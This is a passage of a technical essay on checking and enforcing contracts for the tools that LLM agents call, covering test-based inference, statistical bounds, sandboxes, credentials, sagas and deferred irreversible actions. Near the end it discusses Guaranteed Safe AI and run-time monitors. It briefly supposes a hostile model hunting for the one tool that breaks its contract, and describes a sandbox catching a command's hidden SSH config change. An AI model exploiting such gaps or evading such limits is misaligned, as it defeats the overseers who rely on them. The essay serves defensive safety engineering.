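The methods above check a tool's answers, but to check its effects, a tester has to make a change and then look for it. *CRUDinfer* (Pasqua, Corradini and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that works out whether each operation of an API creates, reads, updates or deletes something. To confirm that an operation creates an item, the program calls it and then reads the item back. To confirm a deletion, it tries to delete the same item twice and checks that the second attempt fails.

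HTTP methods should already indicate this, but in the 13 APIs that the team studied, 90 of 395 operations used the wrong method for what they do. CRUDinfer was right about 95% of the operations it classified, but it left many unclassified and correctly identified only 65% of the total. (A language model that read only the API descriptions identified 99%, but 17% of its labels were wrong.)

CRUDinfer's mistakes matter more than you would expect from their number. One API, for booking cinema tickets, reports success even when a deletion fails, so a second attempt at deletion never produced the expected error. Once everything was gone, the operation behaved like a request that reads an empty list, and in many cases CRUDinfer labelled it as a read. A contract based on that label would have a false frame condition, because the set $W$ of things the call may change would be empty even though the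 call deletes data.

*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a language model to write contracts for an agent's tools. Each contract lists what the agent must have before a call, what the call produces, and how risky the call is. The model can write contracts from the tool's name, schema and documentation, from traces of earlier calls with the state before and after, or from all of these. A filter then uses the contracts to show the agent only the tool it needs next.

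The filter showed the right tool at 84% of 283 steps when contracts came from documentation alone, and at all 283 with traces. For instance, the documentation for a calendar search mentions a list of events, but the next tool needs the ID of a specific event, and the traces show that the search provides it.

On 102 tasks, agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with the learned contracts and 99.0% with hand-made ones, compared with 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools at once. The whole gap between learned and hand-made contracts came from one of the four models, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

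These figures show that learned contracts help an agent choose tools, but they are almost no evidence of whether the contracts describe real services accurately. All 100 tools were synthetic, and the benchmark supplied prepared outputs instead of running them. The traces came mainly from successful runs. The tools therefore had little chance to lag, change without notice or report an error for an action they had carried out. Babu and Iyer acknowledge these limits and recommend human review for tools that send, delete or share things. The contracts also have no frame condition, which would state what a tool leaves unchanged. If the calendar search had emailed every guest, the learned contract could have left that out and the agent would still have scored 98%.

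### What a clean test run is worth

Whichever way a tester gets a contract, the next step is to call the real tool many times and count violations. Suppose $n$ calls produce none. The bound of about $3/n$ mentioned for ShardStore's random tests applies here too, and it comes from a short calculation. If each call independently breaks the contract with probability $p$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

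$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 clean calls, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.03%. An agent that makes 1,000 calls a day could still expect up to 0.3 violations a day, or about 110 a year. Lowering that limit to one a year would take about 1.1 million clean calls. No number of clean calls can prove that the rate is zero.

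For an agent with many tools, the 3/n bound applies to the sum of the tools' violation rates, not just to each rate separately. If each of 20 tools passes $n = 10{,}000$ independent calls, the chance of all those clean runs is at most $e^{-n(p_1 + \dots + p_{20})}$, where $p_i$ is the violation rate of tool $i$. This has the same form as the limit for a single tool, with the sum in place of one rate. A task that calls each tool once therefore has at most about a 0.03% chance of meeting a violation, rather than the 0.6% obtained by adding 20 separate bounds.

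Even a correct bound does not rule out rare faults. A fault that affects one call in 100,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 calls, and that rate may still be too high if the fault is a double charge.

The calculation also assumes that the calls are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose a tester makes the 10,000 calls in 20 sessions, each session goes to one replica, and the replica's condition decides whether the contract holds. The tester then has only 20 observations, and up to 14% of sessions could be faulty. If violations happen only on days when a data centre fails, 10,000 calls in one afternoon count as a single observation, and the bound rises to 95%, which is too high to be useful.

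Old test calls lose their value when the provider changes the tool. A tester might make 1,000 calls a day without a failure but trust only the last seven days of results, because the tool may have changed before then. The upper bound on the failure rate then stays at about 0.043%, however many months the testing has gone on. Even that figure is wrong if the tool changed this morning.

Test inputs usually differ from real ones too. If an agent sends some kind of input up to $r$ times as often as the tests did, the bound rises to $3r/n$. Suppose charges in yen made up one in 1,000 test calls but make up one in ten real calls. Then $r = 100$, and the bound after 10,000 clean calls is 3%. If the tests included no charges in yen, they provide no bound for an agent that makes such charges.

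A clean run means only that the tester's checks found no violations, and the checks may miss some. If they detect each violation independently with probability $c$, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/(cn)$. AGORA+'s checks detected 51% of the artificially altered responses. If real errors resemble those alterations, 10,000 clean calls with similar checks give a bound of about 0.06% rather than 0.03%.

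### Effects outside the observed state

For some effects, $c$ is zero. Let $s'$ be the complete state of the world after a call and $o(s')$ the part that the tester can read. Suppose one tool sends a receipt, and another sends the same receipt but also sends the customer's address to an advertiser. If the tester can't see the advertiser's records, both tools return the same answers and produce the same $o(s')$, so the second passes every test that the first passes, however many calls the tester makes.

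Testing from outside gives much weaker evidence for a frame condition than for a postcondition. A postcondition concerns a few things the tester knows to check, such as the charge for invoice 7, while a frame condition concerns everything else, most of which belongs to the provider, other customers or other companies.

A tester can set up a test to observe more of what a call changes. If a test account contains invoices, comparing all its data before and after a call to `delete_customer` would show whether the call also removes them. A second test account can reveal effects on other customers, and an email address created for the test can reveal unexpected messages. If the tool is a small server on the tester's own machine, the tester can record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This could expose the PDF converter that uploads documents to an outside company, which DCIChecker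 found only by reading source code, but it can't show what the company does with the documents.

A test can also miss effects that happen after it checks for them. If the billing service removes a deleted customer's invoices in a nightly clean-up, a test that looks for them one second after the call will find them all still there.

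## Guarantees that survive a wrong contract

No number of test calls can prove that a tool follows its contract, so it helps if a guarantee's proof relies on less of that contract. A developer can weaken the proof's assumptions, check the tool's answers as they arrive, limit what the tool can do, or prepare a way to undo its actions.

### The invoice proof with weaker contracts

Both rules of the invoice example (at most one charge per invoice, and a charge for every reported payment) can still hold under much weaker contracts. In the contracts below, an error can mean anything, a list can omit any charge, and a request can arrive more than once.

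```
charge(i), sent with idempotency key i
  requires  i is an existing invoice
            every request with key i has the same parameters
  ensures   all requests with key i that arrive within 24 hours
              of the first add at most one charge to i, in total
            n(j) stays as it was for every other invoice j
            (the answer may be anything, or may never come)

list_charges(i)
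  requires  i is an existing invoice
  ensures   every charge in the answer exists and stays on record
            no charge appears or disappears
            (the answer may omit any charge)
```

The key is the invoice number itself, so a crash can't destroy it, as it could destroy a saved random key. The service still forgets keys after 24 hours, so the scaffold charges an invoice only on the day it is due:

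```
when the model asks to charge i:
    refuse unless i is an existing invoice, is due today,
      and the time is before 23:00
    send charge(i) with key i
    tell the model that the outcome is unknown

when the model asks to report i as paid:
    call list_charges(i)
    refuse unless the answer contains a charge for i
```

The scaffold fills in the amount and description from the company's own record of the invoice, which nobody may edit on the due date, so every request with the same key has the same parameters, whatever the model writes. The times are in UTC, because a local day can last 25 hours when the clocks change.

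To prove the first rule, take any invoice $i$ that starts the day with no charges. By *effects*, only a `charge(i)` request can add one. The scaffold sends all these requests between 00:00 and 23:00 on one day. If no request takes more than an hour to arrive, they all arrive before midnight, and so within 24 hours of the first. By the contract, they add at most one charge in total, so $n(i) \le 1$.

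This argument does not depend on any tool's response. It holds however many times the model requests the charge, and it still holds if a second copy of the scaffold runs at the same time, because that copy would use the same key during the same hours.

For the second rule, the scaffold lets a report through only if the list contains a charge for $i$. The contract for `list_charges` implies that this charge exists and that the service won't lose it, and *effects* implies that no other tool removes it. The table compares the assumptions with those of the original proofs.

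| Assumption | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Only `charge(i)` adds a charge to invoice i, and no tool removes one | The same |
| Answers | Successes, listed charges and empty lists are all true | Listed charges are real |
| Repetition | Copies of a request add at most one charge | The same, but only for copies with one key that arrive within 24 hours |
| Visibility | The list shows every earlier charge | Not needed |
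| Stability | Everything above stays true | The same, for a shorter list |

The new version also depends on the one-hour limit on delays and a correct clock. If the provider documents no such limit, the developer can have the scaffold stop sending charges earlier in the day. Stopping at noon would leave 12 hours for a slow request to arrive.

### What the weaker contracts can't promise

Under these contracts, even a model that does everything right may never finish its task. A payment service that ignored every request and always returned an empty list would satisfy both contracts, so they are not enough to prove that any invoice gets paid. Proving that also requires assuming that the service carries out at least one request that day and that the list eventually shows the charge. No test can refute the second assumption, because it has no deadline.

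If the bank declines a card, a service that stores its first result will return the same refusal to every later request with that key, so the customer can't switch to another card until a person steps in. At midnight, the scaffold should give a person every due invoice that has no charge on its list. That person has to ask the provider what happened, because the list may have missed the charge.

The scaffold can still guarantee that it will stop, whatever the model and the tools do, if it also limits how long it waits for each answer. *Bounded Loops* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents in general. It proves limits on spending and running time without assuming anything about the agent, and relies on a check the agent can't access to decide whether the agent succeeded.

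### Checking an answer before using it

The new scaffold still relies on one kind of answer, a charge on the list. Other agents have to rely on far more, because they act on what they look up. *ToolGate*, published in January 2026, describes a scaffold that checks each answer before anything depends on it.

ToolGate keeps a symbolic state, which is a table of named and typed values that the system treats as known. Each tool has a precondition on this table and a postcondition on the tool's answer. When the model asks for a tool, ToolGate does the following:

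1. It searches the available tools for likely candidates and ranks them.
2. It skips any candidate whose precondition the state doesn't meet.
3. It calls the first remaining candidate.
4. It tests the answer against the postcondition. If the answer passes, ToolGate adds it to the state and shows it to the model.
5. If the answer fails, ToolGate discards it, marks the tool as failed and tries the next candidate.

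In one example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns a temperature of 72 and "sunny", but the postcondition also requires the humidity. ToolGate discards the result and calls a second weather tool, which returns all three values.

The checks helped agents on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks on real MCP servers. With both checks, GPT-5.2's average success rate over three kinds of task was 57.0%. It fell to 52.5% without the preconditions, 46.2% without the postconditions, and 37.6% without either. The preconditions stopped 17.6% of tool requests before the call, and the postconditions rejected another 11.8% afterwards. More than half of the postcondition rejections were for empty answers, which often arrive with a success code.

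Rejecting empty results makes sense for a search, but it would be wrong for `list_charges`, which should return an empty list when an invoice is unpaid.

A more serious problem is that ToolGate calls the tool before it checks the answer, and discarding the answer doesn't undo the call. Suppose an agent has two payment services, and the postcondition for each requires a charge ID and a receipt number. The first service charges the customer's card but leaves the receipt number out of its answer. ToolGate would discard the answer and move on to the second service, which charges the card again. The symbolic state would then contain only one of the two charges. Idempotency keys wouldn't help, because each service checks a key only against the keys it has received itself.

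ToolGate's soundness theorem doesn't rule this out. Under the theorem, every run is safe if every contract is sound, but "safe" describes the symbolic state, not the customer's actual bank account. ToolGate also takes its tool descriptions from official documentation, so its contracts can contain the same mistakes.

A scaffold can keep ToolGate's rule for reads and use a stricter one for actions. If the response to an action fails the check, the scaffold treats the outcome as unknown and blocks every other tool that could perform the same action until somebody finds out what happened. Soteria, which ends the run when a postcondition fails, is safer than ToolGate in this case.

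Like Soteria's monitor, ToolGate can test only what the tool reports, so it would accept a well-formed ID for a charge the service never made. Checking the bank's statement through a separate tool would catch this, unless both sources were wrong in the same way.

### Limits outside the tool

No check on answers can establish a frame condition, and weakening the contracts didn't remove the *effects* assumption from the invoice proof. The developer can instead make the unwanted effects impossible. Let $E$ be the set of locations that a tool is able to change, given its credentials and the machine it runs on. Whatever the documentation contains,

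$$s'(\ell) = s(\ell) \quad \text{for every } \ell \notin E.$$

The prover can use $E$ in place of the set $W$ that the contract lists. The frame condition then depends on the component that enforces $E$, such as the operating system or a bank's card limit. That component may have faults too, but it usually gets far more use and testing than a small MCP server. It also covers many tools, so an agent with 50 local tools can rely on one sandbox instead of 50 descriptions.

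For the invoice agent, the developer can give the email tool a credential for the mail service and none for the payment service. The tool then can't charge an invoice, whatever its code does. A database account without write permission would have protected users of DBHub, the server whose older version carried out changes in read-only mode.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that applies such limits to commands an agent runs. Each command gets a temporary copy of the user's working files and can write only to that copy. The command has no network access by default. If a tool needs the network, its traffic goes through a local proxy with a list of permitted hosts. After the command finishes, Cordon lists the files it changed and decides whether to apply the changes to the real ones.

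In one test, an agent investigating a problem with a shop's checkout ran a routine-looking helper command. The command also added data to a configuration file for SSH, which controls remote logins. Cordon found the change in the copy and blocked it before it reached the real file. Cordon compared the files themselves, so it didn't need an accurate description of the command.

Each kind of limit leaves some effects open:

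| Limit | What it can bound | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Which services and operations a tool can use | Side effects of a permitted operation inside the service |
| File sandbox | Which local files a tool can read or change | Anything it sends over a permitted connection |
| Network rules | Which hosts a tool can contact | What those hosts do with the data |
| Spending cap | The total amount lost | Which payments are wrong |

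If the network rules block all hosts, the converter that uploaded "local" PDF files to an outside company can't do so, and the files stay on the machine. But if the user needs that company's service and permits the connection, no rule on the user's side can stop the company from keeping the files or passing them on. $E$ in the formula then includes everything the company could change, which nobody outside it can list. Encrypting the files first would protect their contents, but the company couldn't read them to convert them.

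Credentials have the same weakness when a single permitted call does too much. If the billing service deletes a customer's invoices when it deletes the customer, a credential that permits deleting the customer permits both deletions.

A spending cap works best when the system that moves the money enforces it. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up an agent's purchases across tool calls to keep it within a budget. This prevents the model from overspending, but a monitor that tracks only the calls and their responses can miss a duplicate that the network creates. If a bank enforces a 500-dollar limit on a company card, it counts every payment that reaches it, so the agent can't lose more than 500 dollars. Two copies of a 200-dollar order would still fit within that limit. The invoice agent charges customers' cards, so the payment service would have to enforce a limit for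 each customer.

All of these limits fail if a tool has a way around them. The argument for prevention in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on run-time monitors for agents, depends on the boundary where the monitor is installed. Developers should therefore look for leftover credentials and open connections as well as test the tools. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) warns that a successful task can hide unauthorized use of files, APIs or credentials, so checking only that the agent finished its task isn't enough.

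### Undoing what a call did

If a limit can't prevent an unwanted effect, the scaffold may be able to reverse it. Databases have a standard method for long jobs, the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987. A saga divides the job into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and pairs each step with a compensating step $C_i$ that reverses it. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs

$$C_{j-1},\ C_{j-2},\ \dots,\ C_1.$$

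*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language model agents. In its travel example, the agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order.

Cancelling doesn't undo everything. The traveller may owe fees, and the Berlin hotel may have turned away another guest while it held the room. A saga doesn't guarantee that a half-finished job stays hidden from other people. Chang and Geng's experiments used planning problems, such as rescheduling a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, so they don't show how often real cancellations fail.

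Sagas also depend on the *answers* assumption, because the system must know which step failed. Suppose the Cologne hotel returns an error but has booked the room. The saga cancels everything else and leaves the traveller with a room in Cologne but no transport. If the scaffold treats the error as "unknown", it has to cancel the Cologne room too, so the cancellation must do no harm when there is no booking. This can still fail if the hotel commits the booking late, after the cancellation has arrived and found nothing to cancel.

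A compensating call therefore relies on another tool with its own contract. A refund can time out, and repeating it may pay the customer twice, so it needs its own idempotency key. Giving the invoice scaffold a refund tool would also invalidate the proof of its second rule, which assumes that no tool removes a charge. A refund would not undo a breach of the first rule either, because that rule forbids a second charge at any time, and the customer's account may be overdrawn before the refund arrives.

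### Holding back what nobody can undo

Some actions, such as sending an email, have no compensating step that can undo them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts calls by whether the scaffold can reverse or delay them. It makes a hotel reservation immediately and cancels it if the task fails, but it puts an email in a queue and tells the agent it has done so.

Atomix releases the email only when the group of calls it belongs to is complete and no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. The scaffold must certify the second condition. If it counts a timed-out request as finished but the request takes effect later, that certification is false.

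Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that a scaffold should never send, because the task was about to fail or had become invalid. The causes included a failed tool, a timeout and outdated information.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Restore a saved state and replay | 200 |
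| Atomix | 0 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test, so Atomix didn't reach zero invalid emails by blocking everything. Two other methods also sent no invalid emails, but they needed more code for each tool. The most important row for a prover is the one with the wrong class. The class describes what the tool does, and a developer who chooses the wrong one because of bad documentation loses most of the protection.

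Another test ran GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with each tool call given a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks with no leftover effects. Six of the alternatives completed between 0% and 7%, but restoring a saved state and replaying completed 53%, one task fewer than Atomix. Real services fail far less often, so the test compares the methods under stress but doesn't measure how often a customer would notice the difference.

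Cordon keeps outgoing messages in a similar queue and examines the whole task before releasing them. In its test, it stopped all 45 risky workflows in time, while a set of existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built those workflows around risks that appear only across several steps, the kind Cordon looks for. They acknowledge that its guarantees may not cover services that change or tools whose effects can't be observed.

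If a task ends with two irreversible calls, the first may succeed and the second fail, even if both were held back before being released. Atomix then records what was sent and alerts an operator. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, no scaffold can prevent this kind of partial failure unless the services offer a way to commit the calls together.

### What such a proof is worth

People disagree about whether proofs that rest on assumptions like these deserve much effort. The dispute began with a broader proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) for a family of systems that combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks an AI system's outputs against both. A set of tool contracts is a small world model in this sense.

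In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that such a proof only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used randomized testing library Hypothesis, isn't against formal verification in general, but would rather see researchers list the possible dangers directly and ask why each would or wouldn't occur.

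Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a similar argument using the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause it to fail. The proof didn't cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80%.

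Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model can be vague as long as it is true. For example, a model that only places the temperature below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a material with a melting point of 60 degrees will not melt. The weaker contract for `charge` works the same way, since it allows any answer. Ammann also wants a monitor that compares the running system with the model and switches to a more cautious mode if they differ. Ammann argues that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down.

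A proof about tools depends on assumptions, and monitoring checks whether they hold. One critic replied under Ammann's post that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be right if the guarantee were unconditional. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends keeping the assumptions in a system's safety records. It suggests monitoring assumptions about response times and permissions, for example, and warns that others, such as those about human motives, may be hard to check directly.

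The invoice proof has assumptions of both kinds. A program can test the limit on delays by comparing the time of each charge with the time of its request. It can test whether the service still honours keys by counting the charges for each invoice on the bank's statement every night. But the count finds a duplicate only after the customer has paid, so it can prevent later duplicates but not the first. No program on the company's side can observe everything the payment service does with its customers' data.

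Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original proposal, defends it more strongly in another comment on Ammann's post. He argues that powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness, so a complex system with no proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. This argument is a good reason to prove things about the scaffold, but it applies equally to the tools. A hostile model would look for the one tool that breaks its contract, and a fault that appeared in none of 10,000 random test calls might appear in the first call the model chose.

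I think the critics are right about what a proof establishes but too pessimistic about its use for tools. Ammann considers the approach best suited to areas that people understand well, and a poor fit for making a chatbot's conversation safe. Counting charges on an invoice is much closer to the well-understood areas. It requires a few sentences about a payment service, while Dickson's harder cases require a model of the human body.

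Writing the proof also completes part of the work that Hatfield-Dodds asks for. For example, a developer could easily overlook the one-hour limit on delays when listing dangers, but can't finish the argument about keys without it. A proof doesn't help with dangers that its rules never mention, such as a payment service that sells addresses, so the developer still needs the list. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which requires a proof with every tool call, likewise acknowledges that somebody must connect the mathematical description to the services that carry out the call.
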